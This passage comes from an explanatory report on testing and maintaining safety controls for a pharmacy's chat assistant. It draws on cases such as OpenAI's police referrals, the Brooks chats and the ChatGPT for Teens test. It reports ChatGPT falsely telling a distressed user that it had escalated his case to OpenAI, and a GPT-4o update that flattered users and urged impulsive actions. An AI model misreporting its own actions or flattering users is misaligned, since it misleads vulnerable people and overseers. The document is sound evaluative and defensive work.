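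O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria some months before the letter, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers a referral. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which suggests that OpenAI had no fast way to reach the right officers in 2025.

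OpenAI has relaxed the evidence it needs to identify an imminent risk, but in April 2026 it still described its test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The attack came eight months after the flag, so a reviewer who took "imminent" to mean within days might again decide against referring a similar account. The pharmacy's instructions to its responders should therefore contain worked examples, including some where the danger is serious but has no date.

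Nobody can know what the police would have done with a referral. The province asserts in its filing that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but it depends on what officers could lawfully have done in June 2025. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026).

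### How high the bar for police should be

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI wrote on its website that "we made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the post gives no earlier quarter for comparison, no list of countries and no number of arrests. The total therefore can't show whether OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referrals since Tumbler Ridge, or how many of the referrals were mistaken.

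People who want a low bar argue that a company sees only one part of a person's life. Police may know about a weapon or an earlier threat, so a signal that looks weak to a reviewer could mean more to them. Tumbler Ridge is their best evidence, because OpenAI now says it would refer the account. They can also point to a case that OpenAI linked to in its post. According to Rijo, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer because of two months of chats in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

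The same case worries those who prefer a high bar. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a reader can't tell whether a user proposed a plan or went along with one, so any referral should include both sides of the conversation.

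Scale is the stronger argument for keeping the bar for police reports high. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, and such signs alone don't make anyone a threat. If OpenAI reported one in a thousand of them to the police, it would make 560 reports a week, compared with about 15 now.

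Child protection shows how many reports companies can generate when they report routinely. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. That organisation exists to receive such reports and pass them on, but a local police station that received reports of vague threats at that rate would soon stop reading them carefully.

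A low bar for escalation may also keep people from seeking help. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative may confide in a chatbot because it won't call anyone. This effect is hard to measure because people who decide not to write leave no record.

The formula for a filter's threshold fits this disagreement too, with one addition, because a referral may fail to prevent the attack. Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone, M the harm of an attack, B the harm of a needless referral, and e the probability that a referral prevents the attack. A referral then does more good than harm on average if

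p > B / (B + eM).

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral. If police always prevented the attack, a referral would be justified when the chance of an attack was above about 0.1 percent, the same bar as for the filter. If they prevented one attack in ten, the bar would rise to about 1 percent. Those who stress deterrence argue that B, the harm of a needless referral, is larger than it looks because it includes the effect on people who stop confiding. The argument from Tumbler Ridge is that e, the chance that police prevent an attack, is high. Lowering the bar can also reduce e, and so the value of every referral, because many weak referrals leave police less time for each one.

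OpenAI claims that its referrals help disrupt violent plots, but supports this with links to two news reports. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, the first due in early 2027, though Rijo found no commitment to publish referrals by country. To inform the debate over referrals, the report would need to include the share that police considered credible and any known attacks by users whom OpenAI had reviewed but not referred. Adler, the former OpenAI employee who analysed the Brooks chats, has cautioned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

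Setting a separate threshold for each recipient eases much of the conflict. The R4 row covers "any statement of intent, including doubtful ones". That threshold is right for an in-house responder, because a false alarm only means asking the customer one awkward question, but it would be far too low for sending officers to someone's door. For that step, the pharmacy could require the responder to try to reach the customer first, to believe that someone's life is in immediate danger, and to get a second person's agreement if this takes less than a minute.

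### Promising only what exists

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. After realizing he was wrong, he tried to report the chatbot so that OpenAI could protect other users. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". According to Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, when Brooks asked for proof, the chatbot answered that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it would also trigger one manually.

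None of this had happened. Adler explained in his analysis that ChatGPT could not start a human review or access the system that flags conversations. The replies were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, doubted his own knowledge and asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability. An ordinary user could not be expected to know this.

Brooks also tried a real escalation route, writing to OpenAI's support staff several times to describe the psychological harm and including chat excerpts. Nolan reports Adler's finding that the replies were largely generic, with advice on personalisation settings, and that nobody passed the case to the team responsible for user safety. Adler also found that OpenAI already had classifiers able to detect how heavily ChatGPT was validating Brooks, but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI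 replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

A false promise of escalation can be worse than silence because people who believe that help is coming stop looking for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 customers in danger would call a crisis line if the assistant told them plainly that it couldn't contact anyone, but only five would call if it told them a nurse was on the way. The false promise would then leave 25 people without their best chance of help. A product may therefore promise escalation only through a path that exists and is working at the time.

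The pharmacy can enforce this by having its software, rather than the model, add the sentence "A member of our team is joining this chat", and only after a responder has accepted the case. The output filter blocks any similar promise that the model writes. If nobody accepts the case within two minutes, the customer sees the crisis line's number and a plain statement that no one from the pharmacy is available. Support staff also need a button so they can send a message like Brooks's to the safety team without first deciding how serious it is.

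### Reporting incidents to regulators

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a California report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items, so one form could serve both states. New York's form will also be open to the public.

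The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to the national authority that supervises the market.

| Law | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | From January 1, 2027 |
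| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, once the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The event that starts a deadline matters more than the deadline's length. California's deadline runs from the discovery of a problem, while New York's runs from the determination that it was a critical safety incident. New York's report can therefore be due later, even though Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes its 72 hours as much shorter than California's 15 days. If a developer discovers a problem on March 1 and determines on March 20 that it was a critical safety incident, the report is due on March 16 in California and March 23 in New York. An amendment signed in March 2026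 narrowed the group of developers that New York's law covers and reduced the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

Unlike the other reports, California's 24-hour report is meant to reach someone who may still be able to prevent the harm. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, it goes to an authority with jurisdiction, which can be a police or public safety agency. Its purpose is similar to that of the contact step for R4.

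Few chatbot harms would count as incidents under California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the covered incidents: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or major damage caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge would probably fall below the threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader and includes a single death to which a system contributed indirectly. But it applies to high-risk systems, which most general chatbots are not. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

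The pharmacy rents its model, so neither state law applies to the pharmacy. Its vendor may have to report the incident, but can do so only if it hears about it. Their contract should name a contact at each company and set a time limit for passing on a case.

R5 creates a separate reporting duty for the pharmacy. EU data protection law gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Suppose the alert about the suspicious account arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and the security team opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday. The pharmacy could argue that it became aware of the breach only on Monday. If the authority counts from the alert instead, the team has nine hours left to find out whose data the account obtained and write the report.

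## Testing whether a pairing works

The pharmacy's register estimated 81 percent for the R4 escalation, but when the pharmacy measured each step, the result was 45 percent. The register's other claims are also estimates and could be as far off.

### From a claim to a result

Somebody who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one that the control meets, so the steps have to come in a fixed order. For the filter in R2, with invented figures, they look like this:

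1. Write the claim with a number. The filter stops at least 90 percent of answers that contain misuse instructions and blocks at most 0.1 percent of harmless answers. Without the second half, a filter that blocked everything would pass.
2. Choose cases that represent the risk. Testers collect requests from past incidents, complaints, and pharmacists who know how people misuse medicines. They score plain and disguised requests separately, so that they can weight each kind by its share of real traffic. They also add thousands of harmless questions about the same medicines.
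3. Run a design test, which asks whether the filter would work if everything ran as described.
4. Run an operating test, which asks whether it has in fact run that way over the past few months.
5. Measure the effect on the harm itself. Testers send 300 requests to a private copy of the assistant without the filter, and 200 of the drafts contain misuse instructions. They pass those 200 drafts to the filter, which lets ten through, so it has cut the harm by 95 percent. If they had divided by all 300 requests, they would have credited the filter with 100 answers that were harmless anyway and reported 97 percent.
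6. Record pass or fail against the number in the first step, with the counts, the date, the versions of the model and the filter, and the tester's name. A result too uncertain to decide the matter counts as a fail until somebody tests more cases.
7. Decide what to do on a fail. The pharmacy can repair the filter and test it again, add a second control, switch off the function, or ask a named manager to accept the higher residual risk. The register should state who decides and by when, or the failed control will simply stay in place.

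The fifth step isn't possible for every risk. For R4, the pharmacy can't withhold escalation from half of the customers in danger to see how many more die, so it can only measure how many customers reach a trained person. For R3, it can run the comparison with volunteers.

### Would it work, and has it worked?

The distinction between design and operation comes from financial auditing. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, considers a control's design effective if it would prevent or detect serious misstatements when competent people with the necessary authority operate the control as prescribed. To judge operation, the auditor checks whether the control runs as designed and whether the person running it has that competence and authority.

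Auditors often test a design with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question people along the way. At the pharmacy, a tester could follow a question about fever syrup from the chat window to the pharmacist's screen. If the screen shows a leaflet but not the product the customer bought, the design of R1's control fails, and more staff training wouldn't help.

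For the operating test, the tester could take 60 held drafts from the past three months, including some from nights and weekends, and check who approved each one and when. If an assistant without a pharmacist's licence cleared the queue on busy evenings, the design is sound, but the pharmacy has to fix its staffing or stop the software from accepting approvals from unlicensed staff.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. It does not accept asking alone as enough. For R1, an approval record proves only that a pharmacist clicked a button. A second pharmacist can repeat the check to find out whether the first one got it right. Testing over a longer period also provides more evidence, and a control can have some deviations and still count as effective.

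Auditors generally expect automated controls to be less risky than manual ones if the company manages its computer systems well, an assumption that applies poorly to filters on chat assistants. It makes sense for software that adds up invoices, but a filter has to handle new phrasings every day, some of them from people trying to get past it.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government body that tests advanced AI models, covers users of this kind and proposes five steps for AI developers. First, the developer turns its policy into a requirement, so that "users are not allowed to do this" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing this", and states which attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists its safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, it gathers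 evidence, and outsiders either produce some of it or assess it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough, and ideally lets third parties criticise its reasoning.

The pharmacy's R2 row in the register would be more useful if the owner specified which kind of attacker the "90 percent" refers to. A filter may stop 90 percent of the instructions that a bored teenager asks for but almost none of those sought by someone who spends a week rewording requests.

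The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to set a threshold for how good a safeguard has to be, which these steps don't settle. A hypothetical developer hires attackers to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then uses the result to model how much real misuse that effort would prevent. Because testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, the developer tests them separately and combines the results. This can hide errors that two controls share, as with the blocker and the reviewer in the earlier example.

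### Seeded tests for the five controls

In a seeded test, testers plant cases whose correct handling they already know. Each of the pharmacy's controls needs a different kind of plant:

- Logging (R5): A scripted account collects a fictitious customer's address and prescriptions over three weeks. An investigator who hasn't seen the script gets only the logs and has to work out which account did it, what it learned and when.
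- Blocking (R2): Testers send unfamiliar requests for misuse instructions, mixed with harmless questions that sound similar, through the ordinary chat window. They count the misses and the wrong blocks.
- Human review (R1): Drafts with known wrong doses enter the queue on every shift, and the testers count how many the pharmacists approve.
- Disclosure (R3): Volunteers chat with the assistant, half of them with the notice and half without. Afterwards they say who they think answered and what they would do next.
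- Escalation (R4): A tester sends a staged crisis message at three on a Sunday morning and stops the clock when a human being, rather than an automatic reply, makes contact.

Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. For R4, the pharmacy should put an extra responder on duty during each drill so that no real customer waits longer. It should involve a crisis line only by prior agreement.

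Testers may fail to break a filter because they lack skill. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends first measuring the testers on a system known to be unsafe. If a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt is strong evidence that a system is acceptable, because failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. If another team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems but also 85 percent of acceptable ones, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable system, and even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than the first team's single failure. The pharmacy could have its testers attack the assistant with the filter off before they attack it with the filter on.

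### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the pharmacy stages 60 crisis messages and a responder makes contact in time in all 60 cases. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

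If no events occur in 60 trials, the upper bound on the event rate is about 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. For 300 trials, it is about 1 percent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero observed events don't mean zero risk.

If some trials fail, the range has a lower end too.

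| Failures in the test | Observed failure rate | Range for the true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| 3 of 60 | 5% | 1% to 14% |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

The last row shows the test of R2. The filter stopped 95 percent of harmful answers in the test, and its true miss rate is probably no higher than 9 percent. This supports the claim that the filter stops at least 90 percent of harmful answers, but doesn't establish that it stops 95 percent.

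These ranges come from an exact calculation that any statistics program can do. The textbook shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. For three failures in 60, it gives a range of −0.5 to 10.5 percent, and for none in 60, it gives a range of 0 to 0 percent.

A sample with no errors may provide almost no information about a rare harm. Before review, 200 of the pharmacy's 20,000 daily dosing answers, or 1 percent, were wrong. If a tester reads 300 answers that reached customers and finds no wrong dose, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, so the sample can't rule out that the pharmacists' review has no effect. Planted errors are useful because 300 drafts that each contain one test the reviewer 300 times, while 300 ordinary answers would contain only about three errors.

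Testing for even rarer harms takes an impractical number of trials. According to Kaur, a tester needs 299 trials without the harm to show that it occurs in fewer than one in 100 cases, and almost 30,000 to show that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. She argues that at some point a company should stop enlarging its test and admit that it needs another kind of evidence.

Proving an improvement takes more test cases than setting an upper bound on the harm rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. If a company runs 300 prompts before and after a change and reports fewer failures, the difference may be due entirely to chance.

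A pass mark that allows no failures can also reject a good control. If R4's owner wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of cases fail, 59 trials without a failure are enough. But a process that fails only 1 percent of the time would fail this test almost half the time. With 153 trials and up to three failures allowed, the pharmacy gets the same confidence, and a process with that 1 percent failure rate passes about 93 percent of the time.

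All of this assumes independent trials. If testers write 30 stories about cough medicine and make ten versions of each, the 300 prompts provide much less information than 300 unrelated ones, because a filter that misses one version will often miss the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each story and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With ten versions and ρ = 0.1, the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. If a skilled attacker tries a hundred variations, each based on the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

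Testers also need to decide whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reported harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt but counted only prompts. Readers can therefore estimate what percentage of such prompts are dangerous (between 0.33 and 3.09 percent), but not what percentage of the responses users receive are.

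### Failing groups and familiar cases

In R4, as in R2, a good overall rate can hide poor results in one language. For example, if R4's filter detects 277 of 280 staged messages in English but only eight of 20 in Polish, its overall catch rate is still 95 percent.

Twenty cases are enough to expose this failure. The filter detected eight, so its true catch rate for Polish is probably between 19 and 64 percent. But if it had detected all 20, it could still be missing up to 14 percent. PCAOB similarly notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. The pharmacy should set a pass mark for each group that matters, such as speakers of each language, teenagers, and people who hint at their intent instead of stating it. At 60 cases per group, testing five groups takes 300 cases.

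The owner should name these groups before the test. If someone divides the results into 40 groups afterwards, one or two will probably look bad by chance. That result is a reason to collect new cases from those groups before recording a fail.

A test can also be too easy because the control was trained on the same cases. If the engineers receive the 300 test requests and add every missed phrase to the filter's training examples, the next score will be close to 100 percent, but customers who phrase things differently will get the same answers as before. So the people who write the test cases shouldn't share them with the people who build the filter, and reworded copies of training examples don't count as new cases. Once the engineers have studied the failures, the next test needs a new set of cases.

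This problem is severe for public test sets, because any developer can train on them. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep sets of test prompts under controlled access. She also cites several published attacks that got past a model's refusals by rewording a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. A company should report separately how well its filter handles kinds of attack that its builders hadn't seen.

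Unfamiliar cases still have to resemble real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts scored about 0.19 against one another and 0.055 against the real questions. The test prompts therefore differ from ordinary use, as expected, but the comparison doesn't measure how far they are from real attacks, because researchers have no large public collection of those. The pharmacy, however, can build its test from requests in its own logs if its privacy notice allows this.

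### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and features for accounts it knows or believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

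Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch (July 13 to August 17) and half after (August 25 to September 28). They ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts in both periods.

In one experiment, testers tried to find the point at which OpenAI alerts a parent. They created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert.

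Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that child psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis resource. One alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and another came three days after it. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from the other account, 251 of which warranted a resource. They received two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. Delivery seems to have become faster since an earlier Common Sense Media test, described in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, in which alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours or never came.

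The institute also tested whether ChatGPT itself pointed teenagers towards help. Of 390 mental health prompts, the psychiatrists had marked 201 as warranting a referral. ChatGPT named a hotline, a professional or some other medical resource in response to 77 percent of these before the launch and 74 percent after it. For suicide and self-harm, the figure was 88 percent both times, short of the institute's pass mark of 95 percent.

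The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent overall, but it varied widely by topic. After the launch, it was 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, 3 percent for depression (down from 63) and zero for eating disorders. Other results were better. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and clinicians often found its advice sound. It told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult in 94 percent of the 201 cases, up from 87 percent.

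OpenAI rejected the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a representative said OpenAI checks a parent's identity before linking the accounts, which can take several hours. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, also reported OpenAI's claim that, in its own larger dataset, hotlines appeared more often for users under 18 during the period.

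The Youth AI Safety Institute then checked its accounts and found that testers had linked some less than three hours before the conversations and others earlier. The Institute stood by its interpretation.

The missing alerts are stronger evidence if more links were active. With 12 active links, zero alerts would make a catch rate above about 22 percent unlikely, but with only four, that limit rises to 53 percent. Either way, alerts on new accounts would be far from reliable. These calculations treat each conversation as independent, which may not hold because the testers used only four personas. And if linking can take "several hours", some links more than three hours old may also have been inactive.

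The conclusion about history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of crisis conversations, but they had also been in place for weeks, long enough for any link to become active. The account that produced alerts after the launch was paid, while the new accounts were free. The test can't separate these explanations. A better test would link new accounts, wait two days, and then hold the same conversations on them and on accounts with months of ordinary homework questions. The institute suspects that a teenager with a history of homework questions would be no better protected, but it didn't test this.

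The referral result is firmer because it doesn't depend on the links. Given a result of 74 percent on 201 prompts, the true rate for prompts like these is probably between about 68 and 80 percent, clearly below 95. The drop from 77 percent could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in hotline referrals, but the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen features may not be the cause. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

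OpenAI's data and the institute's could both be right. In the test, hotline referrals for drug use rose from 4 to 58 percent, so if real teenagers ask about drugs more often than the testers did, total referrals could rise while those for depression fall sharply. Needless referrals can also raise the total. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish how often its systems miss a teenager who needs help. The Youth AI Safety Institute had asked for something similar at the launch, when its *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed among the unknowns how often the systems fail to send an alert.

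Two further disputes depend on what OpenAI had promised. The testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and said repeatedly that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them into the teen version over seven days. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. A seven-day test therefore can't show that age prediction fails, but it does show that a child can go a week without the full protections. The testers also found that teenagers could leave Study Hours, periods when new chats start in a tutoring mode, by deleting a single word. OpenAI replied that it had intended this flexibility. Without a written claim to test against, the two sides can disagree about whether the same observation shows a failure or an intended feature.

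Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI, according to ABC News. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses industry funding and says the institute keeps full editorial independence. Its verdict was not lenient, although such funding is usually a reason to suspect leniency.

### False assurances

The number of blocked answers is the easiest figure to get from a filter, but it is a poor measure of safety. The pharmacy's weaker filter blocks about 5,095 answers a day, of which 95 are harmful. If a careless change doubled the roughly 5,000 wrong blocks, a chart of "threats stopped" would show an improvement. If users found a phrase that got past the filter, the count would fall, and a manager might conclude that fewer people were trying. The only way to measure the remaining harm is to check the answers the filter let through and count the harmful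 ones.

Another common mistake is to test only the model instead of the whole product. A vendor's safety report usually describes only the model, but the pharmacy's customers use it with a system prompt, retrieved leaflets, two filters and a chat window. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model. Fable 5's switch to a weaker model, for example, worked in Anthropic's own apps but apparently not in its interface for outside developers.

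Testing the whole product still leaves out the people who use it. NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing and deliberate attacks with field tests, in which people use the system in realistic situations (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). Only a field test would be enough for R3, because the harm lies in what a customer believes.

The people who built a control are also poor judges of it, even if they are honest. They know which requests it handles well, and they tend to judge borderline answers in its favor. X, for example, judged its own response to the Grok images a success. At the pharmacy, the head of safety engineering owns R2 and should repair the filter, but a pharmacist from another team should write the test cases and judge the answers without knowing which version of the filter produced them. For the most serious risks, the pharmacy should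 pay an outside tester and agree in advance that the tester may report a fail to the board.

Finally, a control can be running but not connected to anything, like OpenAI's classifiers in the Brooks case. Those classifiers might have performed very well if tested alone. The pharmacy could make the same mistake if the alert for R5 goes to a former employee's mailbox. The query would run every night, find the right account and log a successful alert. So the test of R5 should continue until somebody suspends the scripted account and it can no longer log in.

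## Keeping the register accurate after launch

A test result describes the product on the day of the test. The pharmacy's filter for misuse instructions (R2) passed with a particular model, system prompt and mix of customers, and any of these can change the following week.

### Why a pairing stops working

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect a probe, a filter that reads a model's internal numbers. They set the probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

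A common measure of filter quality, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, barely reflected this, moving by at most 0.0058. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its filter ranks prompts as well as ever while it blocks many more innocent customers. Shire and Kim found an easy fix, recalibrating the threshold on stored harmless prompts. This restores the false positive rate, but the pharmacy would still need known harmful prompts to find out what the filter now catches.

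An earlier simulation by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, suggested a worse result. When they added small random changes to a toxicity classifier's numerical inputs, the same measure fell from 85 to 50 percent, no better than chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14 percent. They recommend retraining such classifiers after every model update, but caution that real updates may behave differently. The real updates in the later study did, so measuring first and retraining only if necessary seems the better-supported policy.

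Customers change as well. In one experiment in *Available Guardrails* (2026), requests that a system wasn't built to handle rose to 30 percent of its traffic, and the precision of its unchanged policy fell to 75.3 percent. Adjusting the policy raised precision to 93.5 percent, but the system then covered fewer than half of all requests.

A classifier whose accuracy drops from 95 to 80 percent looks normal until somebody supplies the right answers, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out. Statistical monitors can help. In a dedicated test, the monitor Sandoval and Topcu describe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each using a kind of harm left out of its training. But the monitoring in *Available Guardrails* detected a small shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3 percent of the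 time. The pharmacy should therefore retest whenever something changes, without waiting for a monitor to detect a problem.

### Events that force a retest

| Event | What may have changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new model version | Wording, refusals and errors, so possibly every pairing | All five seeded tests, before the new version answers customers |
| Someone edits the system prompt | What the assistant refuses, promises or claims to be | Stored requests for R2 and R4; the comparison with volunteers for R3 |
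| The pharmacy adds a language or a new group of customers | The filters' catch rates and whether people understand the notice | R2, R3 and R4 with cases from that group |
| A supplier changes its filter | Both error rates at the old cut-off | R2 and R4, with harmful and harmless cases |
| The review queue stays full for 30 minutes | How carefully and quickly people decide | Planted wrong doses for R1 and timed handovers for R4, on a busy shift |
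| The assistant gains a tool or a data source | Which records it can open and what the log captures | The scripted account for R5; the walkthrough for R1 |
| An incident or near miss occurs | The row that should have covered it | The original case, variations on it, and a fresh set of cases |

The pharmacy should also repeat every test twice a year, because some changes happen without warning. Its contract with the vendor should require notice of updates and, if possible, let the pharmacy stay on the old version until the tests are finished.

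*RADE* (2026) recommends running each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one. It also proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of requests that get a different outcome from the new version, such as a refusal instead of an answer. If 40 of the pharmacy's 2,000 stored requests change outcome, drift is 2 percent, and somebody reads those 40. Some may be improvements, such as a parent's question about an overdose that the filter no longer blocks. But if the assistant used to recommend 5 ml of syrup and now recommends 10 ml, the outcome is "answer" both times, so the measure doesn't count the change. Dosing answers therefore need a separate comparison with the leaflet.

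### OpenAI's sycophancy update

A retest can only repeat existing tests. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was markedly sycophantic, pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. Automated tests covered abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version.

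Some expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. According to the New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and staff opened a discussion channel about the problem. But people in the A/B test were more likely to return each day. OpenAI launched the update based on those results, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

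The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it checked whether users liked the model, and training had already pushed the model towards what users like. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

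By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Khaleej Times reports that this version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. A company that may need to withdraw an update should know which earlier version passed the relevant test, but OpenAI couldn't know this because it had no test for sycophancy.

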